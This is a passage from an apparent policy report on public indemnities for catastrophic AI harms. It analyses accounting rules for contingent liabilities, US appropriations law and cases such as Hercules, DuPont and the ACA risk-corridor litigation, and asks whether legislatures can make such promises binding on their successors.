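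It flowed in that direction for almost ten years. Then Bank Rate rose, and in October 2022 the Treasury made its first quarterly payment to the subsidiary. By the end of September 2026 the Treasury's net gain had fallen from £123.9 billion to £13.1 billion, according to the Bank of England's *Asset Purchase Facility Quarterly Report* (2026). The rest will disappear in the 2027–28 financial year if losses follow the forecast in the Office for Budget Responsibility's October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026).

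The OBR estimates the lifetime cost, net of the early gains, at £114 billion in present value, or £140 billion after adjusting only for inflation. These figures depend heavily on interest rates. In August the Bank of England estimated a lifetime loss of about £120 billion if rates followed market expectations and about £60 billion if they fell to their estimated long-run level. Changing the pace of gilt sales made little difference to the Bank's estimates.

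A careful reader could have foreseen part of this. The government had announced that the indemnity covered every loss, and the Bank published the size of the gilt holdings. At their peak of £875 billion, each percentage point on Bank Rate would cost the Treasury almost £9 billion a year. But the reader could not have known when rates would rise or how far, and nobody in 2009 could have known how large the holdings would become, since much of the buying came during the pandemic, eleven years later.

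The cash figures were the worst guide to the possible loss, because until 2022 they showed only gains from the guarantee, even as the possible loss grew with every purchase. Market values show losses earlier, but they are easy to misread. The subsidiary's accounts for February 2026 include £150.7 billion due from the Treasury, which is what the Treasury would owe if the subsidiary sold every gilt at market prices on the date of the accounts. The Bank doesn't intend to sell them all, and will hold many until they mature.

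The answer also depends on which benefits count. The bond purchases lowered the government's borrowing costs, and in August the Bank estimated the combined effect of those savings and the indemnity at between a £70 billion loss and a £65 billion gain. In November its range was a gain of £40 billion to £130 billion, largely because it had added income from issuing banknotes. The Bank acknowledged that some of this income would have arisen without the bond purchases. An agency that reports on its own guarantee has some freedom to choose what to count so that the result looks better, which is a good reason for an independent body such as the OBR to publish an estimate too.

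### Probable, possible or remote

Gilts have market prices, so accountants can revalue the Bank's indemnity whenever prices change. For most guarantees they have to judge how likely a payment is. IAS 37, the international accounting standard for uncertain obligations, divides them into three classes:

- *Probable* means more likely than not. If the organization has a present obligation and can estimate the payment reliably, it records a liability on its balance sheet.
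- *Possible* obligations stay off the balance sheet. The organization describes them in the notes and estimates their financial effect where practicable.
- *Remote* obligations need no mention at all.

The size of the payment does not affect this classification. A 60% chance of paying $1 million belongs on the balance sheet, while a 0.01% chance of paying $1 trillion can go unreported, even though its expected cost is more than 160 times as high.

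British departments must also describe each material remote liability and, "where practical", estimate its financial effect. The rule is quoted in *IFRS 17 Insurance Contracts*, a paper by the Financial Reporting Advisory Board, which advises the Treasury on public accounts. Many descriptions give no figure. For example, the Ministry of Defence has given an unquantified indemnity against anthrax claims from Gruinard Island, where Britain tested biological weapons during the Second World War.

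The rule doesn't require a probability, so a department may give the Treasury one when it seeks approval and then leave it out of its public accounts.

Another standard, IFRS 17, would treat some of these promises as insurance. The department would record the present value of the expected cost plus an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for rare and severe losses. In March 2025 the Treasury asked the Financial Reporting Advisory Board whether this made sense for one-off indemnities. The board's paper, *IFRS 17 and remote contingent liabilities* (2025), reports that many departments and the Government Actuary's Department thought it did not. They argued that the figures would be educated guesses, because there were no past claims to learn from, and would mislead readers more than leaving them out. A department would also record a large expense on the first day and reverse it over later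 years if nothing happened.

The paper's example weakens the second complaint. It describes an indemnity with a maximum of £15 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a claim each year, so the expected payout is at most £15 million a year. The first-day expense would be large only if the promise ran for decades or the uncertainty allowance was many times the expected loss. The complaint about guesswork is stronger, but the Treasury already asks for a probability, with supporting evidence, before it approves a new indemnity. If that estimate is good enough to support the Treasury's decision, it could also be of some use to readers of the accounts, provided the department explained how uncertain it was.

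The board later reconsidered the standard's scope. Under the revised guidance, an indemnity for risks that a supplier faces in carrying out a government contract may not count as insurance risk, according to CIR Magazine's *Public sector urged to check IFRS 17 scope after FRAB changes*. A promise to compensate another party if an uncertain event harms it can still count. An AI indemnity looks more like such a promise, because the developer would face the liability whether or not it worked for the state. IFRS 17 covers contracts, so a scheme that Parliament created by statute, without contracts with developers, might fall outside it.

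### The example indemnity under different rules

Other public-sector standards mostly use the same test. IPSAS 19, the international standard for governments, closely follows IAS 37. In the United States, SFFAS 5 also separates probable, reasonably possible and remote losses. SFFAS 51 has separate rules for federal insurance programs, which must record unpaid claims from events that have already happened. Programs that charge premiums also record any amount by which expected losses on their remaining cover exceed their unearned premiums.

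Statisticians use the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Government Finance Statistics Manual* to measure public debt. They record expected losses on guarantees that a government issues in large numbers on similar terms, such as those for student loans. A one-off guarantee generally stays out of the debt figures until someone calls on it. IMF staff grade countries against a standard of good practice, the *Fiscal Transparency Code*. A government meets the basic level by publishing all its guarantees, their beneficiaries and the total exposure at least once a year. For the advanced level, it must also publish the probability of having to pay.

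The table applies these rules to a 0.01% yearly chance of a $1 trillion payout, before any disaster has happened.

| Rules | On the balance sheet | Elsewhere in the published information |
|---|---|---|
| IAS 37 and IPSAS 19 | nothing | nothing required |
| UK rule for remote liabilities | nothing | a description, with an estimate where practical |
| IFRS 17, if it applies | expected payout plus an uncertainty allowance | the main risks and assumptions |
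| SFFAS 5 | nothing | nothing required |
| SFFAS 51, with premiums equal to expected cost | no expected loss beyond the premiums | a description of the program |
| IMF statistics manual | nothing until someone calls on it | a memorandum item |
| IMF transparency code | no accounting rule | total exposure and, at the advanced level, probability |

A British department could easily give a figure, because the contract or the law would state the $1 trillion limit. Under IFRS 17, the liability would be based on a probability-weighted average, which would be far smaller. With a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion payout each year for ten years, the expected cost has a present value of about $0.85 billion at 3% interest, less than a thousandth of the possible bill. The allowance for uncertainty would raise the liability, but nobody could work out the size of the possible payout from the total.

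Whether a payout counts as remote or probable also depends on the period considered. Counting all three disasters, the state has a 1.11% chance of paying in any one year, which most accountants would call remote. At that same yearly risk, the chance of at least one payout over 63 years is more than 50%, so an accountant who judged the scheme over that period could call a payout probable.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

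A short note could give readers the information these rules leave out. For the example indemnity, it might look like this, though the figures for lost revenue are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Maximum exposure | $1 trillion per event, with no limit on the number of events |
| Expected cost | $0.88 billion a year before premiums, rising to $5.2 billion if the $500 billion disaster is ten times as likely |
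| Scenarios | payouts of $30 billion (1% a year), $480 billion (0.1%) and $1 trillion (0.01%) |
| Correlation with revenue | in the largest disaster, tax revenue also falls by $400 billion a year for two years, so the state must find $1.8 trillion |

The note should give the maximum and the expected cost together. The maximum alone could make any guarantee look ruinous. In May 2026, the Bank of England's gilt purchases had an authorized maximum of £524.9 billion, but the Treasury would lose that much on the gilts themselves only if they became worthless. The expected cost alone makes a guarantee look safer than it is, as a budget score does. Scenarios show how the two figures are related, and the note should explain that their probabilities come from expert judgment rather than past claims.

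The last row covers *wrong-way risk*, the risk that a guarantor is weakest when people call on its guarantee. The British checklist includes a related question about which of a department's other liabilities have similar triggers, but it has no question about tax revenue. A department couldn't answer a question about revenue by itself, because the Treasury or the OBR would have to model how an AI disaster would affect the economy.

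### Whether publishing a guarantee encourages reliance on it

Some officials might prefer to keep such a promise vague. If developers know that the state will pay for losses above $20 billion, they have less reason to prevent such losses. Investors may lend to a risky developer at lower interest rates, and lawyers may treat a published ceiling as a target. A government that stays silent can still refuse to pay, and the uncertainty might make companies more careful.

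The accounting rules also give ministers an incentive to be vague. Under the Treasury's framework, a commitment with a vague trigger or payment mechanism will usually not count as a contingent liability. A minister who hinted at a rescue could therefore avoid the checklist and the notice to Parliament that a precise promise would require. The government's separate *Guidance for managing government’s implicit liabilities* covers costs it may have to meet without a formal promise.

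But silence stops people from relying on the state only if they believe it might refuse to pay. Few would expect it to refuse after a disaster that left hundreds of billions of dollars in uncompensated losses. Developers could then count on public money without paying the premiums or meeting the conditions that an explicit promise can carry. Those terms do more for safety than secrecy would, and the state has to publish them anyway for victims to know what they can claim.

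The case for secrecy is stronger when publication could cause the loss. Depositors might run from a bank if the government published a high probability of its failure. With an AI indemnity, the risk is instead that an attacker might learn from a detailed scenario which systems to target. Under British rules, if a liability must stay confidential, the department informs the chairs of the relevant parliamentary committees and tells Parliament openly once the need for secrecy has passed. For an AI scheme, the government could publish the amounts and probabilities and show the technical details only to those chairs.

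## Agent Orange: why US officials cannot promise unlimited indemnity

A US agency generally can't give an open-ended indemnity unless Congress has passed a law allowing it, whereas a British department can take on a large guarantee with the Treasury's consent and no vote in Parliament. If a US official gives an indemnity without that authority, the company that relied on it may have to bear the loss. A company that merely assumes the government will pay is in an even weaker position. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled against two such companies, which had manufactured Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam.

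### The manufacturers' claim

Between 1964 and 1968 the government ordered Agent Orange from several chemical companies under the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to fill military orders. The military prescribed the formula and had the companies mark the drums with an orange band but no description of the contents. In the late 1970s veterans began suing nine manufacturers, alleging that dioxin, a toxic byproduct, had made them ill. The manufacturers settled for $180 million in May 1984, hours before the trial. According to the Supreme Court's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), Hercules paid about $18.8 million of the settlement and Wm. T. Thompson about $3.1 million. The two companies had also spent more than $9 million on their defense.

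Both companies asked the government to reimburse them. Their contracts didn't promise reimbursement, so they argued that the circumstances implied such a promise. Thompson pointed out that the government had forced it to make the product under threat of fines, dictated the specifications and known more than the company did about the dangers. Both companies also relied on a 1918 case about a dry dock that flooded when a sewer broke. The Court held in that case that a builder who follows the government's plans isn't responsible for defects in them.

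The Court rejected the claims by six votes to two. It could enforce an unwritten promise only if the two sides had actually reached an understanding, and it had no power to invent a promise just because the result would be fair. By supplying specifications, the government had implied that a company following them could make the product, but not that the government would pay if other people later sued the company.

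The Court considered whether a contracting officer in the 1960s would have agreed to indemnify Thompson. The officer probably hadn't, because the Anti-Deficiency Act prohibited open-ended indemnities. Congress had also passed detailed laws allowing indemnities for particular activities, such as nuclear power, and those laws would have been unnecessary if an indemnity could be implied. The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages for obeying orders issued under it, but the Court read this as a defense for companies that are sued, not a promise to repay companies that settle.

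Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that the rules on indemnities were much vaguer in 1964 than they later became, so an officer might well have thought that a promise was possible. He wanted a lower court to examine the evidence. He also cited a 1943 ruling that let an agency give a limited indemnity in place of insurance. The majority answered that the Act applies even to limited promises if no appropriation covers them. Breyer's history makes it less certain what an officer would have agreed to at the time, but it doesn't show that Congress had provided money for an indemnity.

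The companies also argued that "simple fairness" entitled them to indemnity. The Court rejected this argument, partly because veterans couldn't sue the government for injuries connected with their service. Nearly 300 plaintiffs who had opted out of the settlement lost their cases against the manufacturers, because the law shields contractors who follow government specifications and warn of the hazards they know about. Indemnity would have repaid the companies without giving any veteran a new right to compensation.

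### Why a low probability doesn't help

Under the US Constitution, no money can leave the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that provides money for a stated purpose. The Anti-Deficiency Act (31 U.S.C. § 1341) prohibits officials from spending or committing more than an appropriation contains. It also prohibits them from committing the government to pay before Congress has appropriated the money, "unless authorized by law".

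The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, treats a contingent liability as a commitment and measures it by how large the payment could be, giving little weight to its probability. The example indemnity has no overall limit, so an agency couldn't sign it even if it had the $8.8 billion that ten years of cover is expected to cost.

GAO explained its reasoning in 1983 in *Assumption by Government of Contractor Liability to Third Persons*. Nobody can set a maximum price on deaths and injuries in advance, so an official who promises to cover them can't know whether the appropriation will be large enough. The rule is older than GAO. In 1909 the Treasury refused to let another department indemnify a railroad against accidents involving government employees who rode small "velocipede" cars along its tracks.

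GAO made one exception in 1980, when it let the government indemnify an electric utility because no other company could supply the power and every customer in the same class had to accept the same terms. An AI developer could also require the same indemnity clause from all its customers, but agencies can buy models from several competitors. GAO has refused to extend the exception even to other services from electric companies.

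An official who violates the Act faces discipline, which can include suspension, according to provisions reprinted in PEER's *Antideficiency Act* (2019), an environmental group's handout for public employees. A knowing and willful violation is also a crime. The other party to the agreement can lose far more. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006) describes a 1926 case in which an agency had leased offices for several years with an appropriation for only one. The Supreme Court held that the lease created "no binding obligation" after the first year. The rule is harsh on a landlord who trusted an official, but without it any official could commit the government to spending that Congress had never approved.

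### An indemnity that lasted 64 years

Even a clear written indemnity can fail if no statute authorizes it. In 1940 the government hired DuPont to build and run a plant in Morgantown, West Virginia, that made chemicals for munitions. It agreed to cover DuPont's losses "of any kind whatsoever" from the work, unless the company's managers acted in bad faith or failed to take their usual care. Forty years later Congress passed the Superfund law, which makes companies pay to clean up polluted sites. DuPont spent about $1.3 million on lawyers and consultants for an investigation of the Morgantown site and asked the government to reimburse it.

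In 2002 the Court of Federal Claims refused to award DuPont the money. According to GAO, the judge thought the company was clearly entitled to it under the contract, but held the indemnity clause void under the Anti-Deficiency Act and suggested that DuPont ask Congress for relief.

In *E.I. Du Pont de Nemours and Company, Inc. v. United States* (2004), the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, reversed the decision, relying on the Contract Settlement Act of 1944. Congress had passed that law to wind up war contracts quickly, and it let agencies indemnify contractors as part of a settlement, regardless of restrictions in other laws. When the government ended DuPont's contract in 1946, the settlement preserved the old indemnity, and the 1944 law made that valid even if the original promise wasn't. Neither side could find a copy of the settlement, so the courts reconstructed its terms from standard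 forms and similar agreements. LexBlog's *Federal Circuit Requires Government to Indemnify Contractors for CERCLA Remediation Costs* (2014) reports that the same court ruled for oil companies that year in a dispute over wartime aviation fuel contracts, again reversing a decision based partly on the Anti-Deficiency Act.

DuPont had a written promise and a statute behind it, while Thompson had neither. The wording of DuPont's promise also mattered, because it covered losses of any kind. The government argued that nobody in 1940 could have foreseen the Superfund law, but the court did not limit the promise to foreseeable losses. An AI indemnity with equally broad wording could commit the state to pay for liabilities that a legislature creates decades later.

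Courts may also have to decide whom an indemnity protects. In a March 2026 petition to the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice (2026) disputed whether the nuclear indemnity for government contractors covers a private company that later bought material produced under a government contract. Businesses that adapt or resell an AI developer's model would raise the same question.

### What a lawful promise would be worth

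Suppose an AI disaster leaves a hospital with a valid $10 million claim against a developer that can no longer pay. A federal agency has agreed to indemnify the developer, which would pass any payment on to the hospital. The amount the hospital could collect the day after the disaster would depend on how the agency had made its promise lawful.

The agency could have promised a fixed maximum and set the money aside. In 1968 GAO accepted a government agreement to pay for damage to rented buses, because the bill couldn't exceed the value of the buses. With $50 million set aside for AI claims, the hospital could collect in full after a small accident. If claims totaled $50 billion and the agency paid the same fraction of every claim, the hospital would get $10,000. A larger reserve would pay more, but the agency couldn't use that money for its ordinary work in the meantime.

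The agency could instead have promised to pay from whatever appropriation it had left when the loss occurred, while stating that Congress need not provide more. The Army used such a clause at the 1980 Winter Olympics in Lake Placid, where New York State supplied guards and one of them was injured. Enough money remained to reimburse the state. GAO later acknowledged that the money might have run out near the end of the fiscal year, and that injuries to many guards early in the year could have used up the rest of the Army's appropriation for the Games. Lawyers from the American Bar Association called this kind of clause a "naked promise", and GAO agreed. After a large AI disaster, the hospital would be competing for what was left of one agency's budget, and its best hope would be for Congress to vote more money.

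The developer's position would be much stronger if officials had *contract authority*, a law that lets them make binding promises before the money is available. Congress has given such authority for nuclear accidents, the 1976 swine flu vaccination program and, through Public Law 85-804, defense-related contracts. The developer would have an enforceable contract, and a bank might lend the hospital money because of it. But the agency might still have no cash the day after the disaster, in which case Congress would have to appropriate some or the developer would have to sue.

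A *permanent indefinite appropriation* provides the money in advance, with no expiry date and no fixed amount. The best-known example is the Judgment Fund, which pays court judgments against the United States and lawsuit settlements. Its statute, the U.S. Code's *Judgments, awards, and compromise settlements*, provides that "Necessary amounts are appropriated" when a payment meets its conditions.

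Congress used to control the payment of claims much more closely. In the early republic it reviewed nearly every claim and granted about 6% of petitions, often after years of delay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Restrict Monetary Civil Settlements* (2025). Later the courts decided the claims and Congress voted the money, refusing only 15 judgments in about 70 years. The votes mostly caused delay and interest charges, so in 1956 Congress created the Judgment Fund to pay judgments of up to $100,000 without a vote on each one. It removed the limit in 1977, and the Fund pays out billions of dollars a year.

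The Treasury usually processes an electronic request in two weeks, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The form accepts at most $99,999,999.99 per entry, so a single $30 billion payment would need 301 entries. Only a federal agency can submit a request, so the hospital couldn't, and the agency would need a final judgment or settlement. The Fund pays only if no other money is legally available, and it creates no right to compensation. Hercules and Thompson got nothing from it because they had lost in court.

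After a disaster, an administration might be tempted to compensate victims by settling their lawsuits against the government. The Judgment Fund can pay such a settlement only if it could have paid a court judgment in the same case. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense argues in its *Judgment Fund Fact Sheet* (2026) that Congress created the Fund to pay legitimate legal liabilities promptly, not to finance major policy decisions. Paying $480 billion in settlements without a vote would certainly be a major policy decision.

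Congress could make lawsuits unnecessary by creating a separate permanent appropriation for AI claims and letting an official approve payments. The hospital might then have its money within weeks. When a Senate subcommittee asked in 1986 how to fund nuclear indemnities, GAO replied that "it is impossible to maximize both the assurance of payment and congressional flexibility."

### What Congress would have to write

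Without a new law, an agency that buys an AI system could promise to cover a fixed amount of damage connected with the contract, if the promise served the purpose of the agency's appropriation and the agency reserved the money. It could also pay for the developer's insurance, as the US Maritime Commission did for contractors testing its ships in the 1940s. However, insurers sell at most a few hundred million dollars of AI cover. A defense contract might qualify for a broader indemnity under existing law. None of these options would protect a developer's ordinary commercial business.

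A developer also couldn't count on an implied promise of indemnity if the government compelled it to build a system under the Defense Production Act. Thompson argued that such compulsion implied a promise, and lost. The developer would need a written indemnity, authorized by statute, before starting work.

To create the example indemnity, Congress would have to pass a law with provisions like these.

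| Provision | What it would contain | Likely result of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | permission for a named official to sign indemnities before money is available | the agreements are void |
| Amount | losses above $20 billion, up to $1 trillion of state money per event, and any limit on the number of events | disputes over when payments start and stop |
| Companies covered | developers, and any businesses that adapt or deploy their models | lawsuits by companies that want to be included |
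| Losses covered | a list of harms, and a rule on liabilities that later laws create | courts may interpret broad wording against the government, as in DuPont's case |
| Victims' rights | a direct claim on the government, and a right to sue if it refuses | victims depend on the developer to claim for them |
| Money | a permanent appropriation for approved claims | Congress has to vote the money after the disaster |

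If Congress did not want to give up its vote on a $1 trillion payment, it could create a permanent appropriation for the first $50 billion of the state's share and vote on anything more. That would cover the state's $30 billion share of the most likely disaster in the example. After the $500 billion disaster, victims would receive $50 billion of state money promptly and wait for Congress to decide on the other $430 billion. A permanent appropriation for the full amount would remove that wait unless a later Congress repealed it.

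## Unpaid health insurers: whether Congress can bind later Congresses

A later Congress can stop payments without repealing anything by withholding the money. Congress did this to health insurers in the 2010s. They eventually won about $12 billion in the Supreme Court, but some had closed by then.

### The promise and the rider

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 made insurers accept customers regardless of their health. Nobody knew how much the new customers' care would cost, so for the first three years, 2014 to 2016, the Act shared the risk through a program called risk corridors. Each plan had a target, roughly its premiums minus administrative costs. A plan whose costs fell more than 3% below the target owed the government part of the difference. If costs ran more than 3% above the target, the Act provided that the government "shall pay" the plan part of the excess. Under the formula, a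 plan with a $100 million target and $110 million in costs would receive $4.1 million.

Insurers' losses turned out much larger than their gains. The Yale law professor Abbe Gluck, in *Holding Congress to its Word*, partly blames the Obama administration, which let people keep older plans that didn't meet the Act's standards. Many insurers had set their 2014 premiums without knowing this would happen.

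Senator Marco Rubio called the payments a "taxpayer-funded bailout for insurance companies" and proposed a rider, a clause attached to a spending bill, to block them. Congress passed it at the end of 2014 and renewed it for the next two years. The rider barred the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) from using the money in that bill for risk corridors, but it did not repeal the law promising the payments. HHS kept telling insurers that the government would pay in full, but it could distribute only what profitable plans had paid in. According to Gluck, that came to 12.6% of what insurers expected. At that rate, the plan with $110 million in costs would have received about $517,000.

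### Why the insurers won

Dozens of insurers sued, and the trial judges disagreed. Judge Bruggink ruled that Congress "has the right to nullify what would otherwise appear to be binding commitments", Courthouse News reported. In 2018 the Federal Circuit held that the Act had created a debt but that the riders had cancelled the part not covered by payments from profitable plans.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in April 2020 by eight votes to one. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Maine Community Health Options v. United States*, sets out the majority's reasoning. Congress had written "shall pay" in this section and "may" in others. It had also limited some of the Act's other programs to available appropriations, but not this one. The Anti-Deficiency Act binds officials but doesn't stop Congress from creating a debt by statute before providing any money to pay it.

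The majority then held that the riders had not cancelled the debt. The riders closed off one source of money after the obligation had arisen, and they didn't mention repeal. Courts are especially reluctant to find an unstated repeal in a spending bill, because members of Congress have to pass such bills regularly and can't check each one against every earlier law. The result might have been different if Congress had expressly revoked the obligation or replaced the payment formula.

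The remaining question was whether the insurers could sue. The Tucker Act lets people claim money from the United States if a statute "can fairly be interpreted as mandating compensation", and the majority thought "shall pay" met that test. The insurers could therefore collect from the Judgment Fund without another vote in Congress.

Justice Alito, the only dissenter, assumed for the sake of argument that the debt existed, but objected that Congress had never said insurers could sue. In recent cases, the Court had refused to infer such a right from other laws. He called the result "a massive bailout for insurance companies" and wanted more briefing and a second argument (Howe 2020, *Opinion analysis*). His complaint about consistency is reasonable, but Congress could avoid the problem in an AI indemnity by writing the right to sue into the law.

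### What the wait cost

HHS announced each year's payments the following November, so insurers learned in late 2015 how little they would get for 2014. The Judgment Fund payments began in August 2020, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Government Starts Making $12 Billion in ACA Risk Corridors Payments* (2020). Insurers had waited almost five years for the 2014 money and almost three for the 2016 money. Their win in the Supreme Court didn't settle every claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Ripple Effects* (2020) counted more than 64 similar cases still pending, including a class action that Health Republic had brought in 2016. In the *Joint Status Report* (2020) that followed the ruling, the company was still asking the trial court to lift a stay and enter judgment.

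By one count that Gluck cites, 18 insurers in the new markets stopped operating. The Act had also created 23 nonprofit insurers called CO-OPs. By the summer of 2016, 16 of them had failed, and experts think the rider contributed. Estimates suggest that nearly a million people lost their coverage as a result, some in the middle of the year. Many of these insurers were new and had priced badly, so some might have failed even if the government had paid them in full. Premiums also rose for customers of the surviving insurers, and economists estimated that the missing money could explain up to 86% of the growth in premiums from 2015 to 2017.

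The Commonwealth Fund's *Supreme Court Tells Government Honor Its Obligations ACA Insurers* points out that the late payments would have a very different effect from timely ones. The program was meant to keep insurers in the market and premiums down while everyone learned what the new customers cost, and by 2020 that period was over. Like the CO-OPs, a hospital that went bankrupt while waiting for AI compensation wouldn't reopen when the money arrived, though its creditors might benefit.

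### Savings banks and gold bonds

The health insurers relied on a statute, whereas savings banks, known as thrifts, relied on contracts in their dispute with the government. The thrifts' case is closer to an AI indemnity in one respect, because it began with a government insurer that had run out of money. High interest rates ruined hundreds of thrifts in the early 1980s. The federal corporation that insured their deposits had reserves of $4.55 billion in 1985, when closing all the insolvent thrifts would have cost an estimated $15.8 billion. By 1988 the corporation was insolvent by more than $50 billion, according to the Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996).

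Regulators offered healthy companies favorable accounting if they took over failing thrifts. Suppose a thrift owed depositors $100 million and had assets worth $80 million. A buyer could record the missing $20 million as an asset called supervisory goodwill and count it toward the capital that regulators required. The arrangement cost the government nothing at the time. In 1989 Congress prohibited the practice, which left many buyers with too little capital. Three of them sued. Regulators had seized and liquidated two, and the third survived by raising private money.

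The government's main defense was the *unmistakability doctrine*, under which a contract doesn't surrender a sovereign power, such as the power to change banking law, unless it does so in unmistakable terms. Seven justices ruled for the thrifts but disagreed about why. Justice Souter, writing for four of them, held that the doctrine didn't apply because the contracts left Congress free to change the rules and only assigned the cost if it did. Justice Scalia, writing for the other three, thought this got around the doctrine too easily, since almost any contract can be described as a promise to pay damages if something changes. He applied the doctrine and found the promise clear enough to satisfy it.

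Under either view, the thrifts could not keep their old accounting rules but could claim damages. The safest AI indemnity would meet Scalia's stricter test by stating explicitly that the government will pay the difference if a later law reduces the cover.

Bondholders had a stronger promise than the thrifts but got no compensation when Congress broke it. John Perry owned a $10,000 government bond from the First World War, payable in gold coin "of the present standard of value". In 1933 Congress cancelled such clauses, and the next year the president cut the gold content of the dollar from 25.8 grains to about 15.2. Perry asked for $16,931.25, the number of new dollars that contained the promised amount of gold, but the Treasury offered him only the bond's face value of $10,000.

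In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court majority held that Congress had no power to cancel the gold clause in government bonds. The majority reasoned that if Congress could change the terms of its bonds whenever they became inconvenient, the government's credit would be "an illusory pledge". The opinion also quoted a 1934 ruling on insurance policies that the government had sold to servicemen. Congress had tried to cancel some of these policies to save money during the Depression, and the Court held that it could cut gifts but not contractual debts.

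Yet Perry recovered nothing beyond the $10,000, because the majority found that he hadn't shown a loss. The government had lawfully taken gold coin out of circulation and restricted its export, so he couldn't have sold the coins for more, and he hadn't shown that $10,000 in paper bought less than he was entitled to. The majority said that paying him the extra $6,931.25 would have been "an unjustified enrichment". Four justices disagreed, and McReynolds, in *Gold Clause Cases*, called the outcome a repudiation of national obligations.

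The amounts at stake may have affected the rulings. About $12 billion of gold-clause debt was still outstanding, and paying every holder at the rate Perry claimed would have cost about $8.3 billion more, equal to 29% of the public debt. The health insurers' $12 billion was well under 1% of a year's federal spending. Two cases can't show that judges enforce small promises but find reasons not to enforce ruinous ones, and the purchasing-power argument in *Perry* was serious. But a company relying on a $1 trillion indemnity should give *Perry* more weight than the insurers' victory.

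### Why a sensible promise may not be sensible to keep

Congress could have made its promise honestly in 2010 and still refused payment in 2014. A policy that is best to announce may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, a problem economists call *time inconsistency*. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives patents as an example. A government promises inventors a monopoly so that they will invent, but once the invention exists, everyone else would be better off if the government cancelled the patent.

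They also put the problem mathematically. Let *S* be social welfare, π₂ the government's policy after a disaster, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ what companies do before and after it. The functions *X*₁ and *X*₂ describe how those choices depend on policy. A government that decides only after the disaster takes *x*₁ as given and chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0

The best policy chosen in advance would satisfy a longer condition:

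∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The added term measures the benefit of what companies did earlier because they expected π₂. Nobody can change *x*₁ after the disaster, so a government that looks only forward leaves that term out.

The government gained a lot from its promise to the insurers. Because they trusted it, they charged lower premiums, which saved the government money on the subsidies it gave their customers. By the end of 2014 the government had already received much of that benefit, so the payments looked like an expense with no return. A state that had indemnified AI developers would be in the same position after a disaster, because it would already have received the premiums, security measures and disclosures it had asked for in return.

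A government can also break its word by being more generous than it said it would be. In Kydland and Prescott's other example, a government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain and says it won't protect them if they do. People build there anyway, because they know the government will build dams once the houses exist. A cap on an AI indemnity is therefore as hard to believe as the promise to pay up to it. Whether a government pays less or more than it promised may depend on who receives the money. Refusing to pay an insurance company or an AI developer is popular, but refusing to pay hospitalized victims is not, so a scheme that paid victims directly would probably be harder to abandon.

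### Whether a legislature can tie its successors' hands

The traditional view is that Congress can't solve this problem by passing a law that no later Congress could repeal. In an 1853 case quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), the Supreme Court said that no legislature can "disarm their successors" of powers that the people have given them. The Court later let Ohio move a county seat that an earlier law had "permanently established" in Canfield. The legal scholars McGinnis and Rappaport, quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), object that an unrepealable law would work like a constitutional amendment, for which the Constitution has its own, much harder procedure.

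Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, think the rule against binding later legislatures has no good justification. They imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal either the ban or the requirement itself. Entrenching laws in this way would let a government make believable commitments, and lenders might charge it less interest if only a supermajority could cancel its debts. They answer the fear of reckless majorities by arguing that a majority can already do harm that is hard to reverse, by selling off public land cheaply or starting a war.

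Their argument is better as a case for changing the law than as something an AI developer could rely on, because American courts still follow the traditional rule. They take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched law. They admit that a later legislature could get around the bicycle ban without changing it, for example by renaming the park a recreational area, but they think courts can detect such tricks, as courts do in tax cases. Such tricks would be harder to detect with AI, because the line between an AI failure and an ordinary software failure is unclear.

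Some federal laws already use a weaker form of entrenchment, a clause under which later laws can override them only expressly. Such a clause would protect an indemnity against a vague rider, but not against a majority willing to vote openly for repeal.

People with claims against the state have less legal protection in Britain. Parliament is sovereign, so it can repeal any Act and no court can strike down the repeal. In 1942 British forces destroyed oil installations in Burma to keep them from the Japanese army. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled in 1964 that the Crown owed the owners compensation. Parliament responded by cancelling the claim retroactively in the War Damage Act 1965. In the United States, a similar law could violate the Fifth Amendment, which protects private property. The Congressional Research Service gave this warning about any attempt to cancel the insurers'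 claims without compensation.

Even so, Britain became one of the world's most trusted borrowers. The economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast, in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), traced this to the revolution of 1688. Kings had often changed the terms of their loans after receiving the money. Once Parliament controlled the finances, the king could no longer do this alone, and the kind of wealthy people who lent to the state had a voice in Parliament. On this account, lenders trusted the state because power was divided and someone with a stake in repayment could block a default.

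Disaster victims have much less leverage than bondholders. An unpaid bondholder can refuse to buy the next bond, which the government will soon need to sell, but a hospital with a claim for AI damage has nothing to withhold. Developers and insurers have more leverage than victims because the state will want their cooperation again. That is one reason to give rights under the scheme to them as well as to victims.

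### Five devices and a $1 trillion claim

The table ranks five ways of making the promise, from easiest to hardest to undo. It assumes the $5 trillion disaster has happened and the state owes its full $1 trillion under the example indemnity.

| Device | What Congress would have to do to escape | What happens to the $1 trillion claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute ("shall pay") | nothing, if it only wants delay; an express repeal to cancel the debt | claimants sue and wait years for the Judgment Fund |
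| Permanent appropriation | repeal it by a simple majority | payments can start within weeks, but Congress can stop them partway |
| Treaty | pass a conflicting law and answer to the other countries | foreign governments can press for payment; US victims may have no right to sue |
| Contract right | break the contract and owe damages | an enforceable debt, probably paid late |
| Prefunded account outside the treasury | seize the money | full protection for about $10 billion after ten years of premiums, or 1% of the claim |

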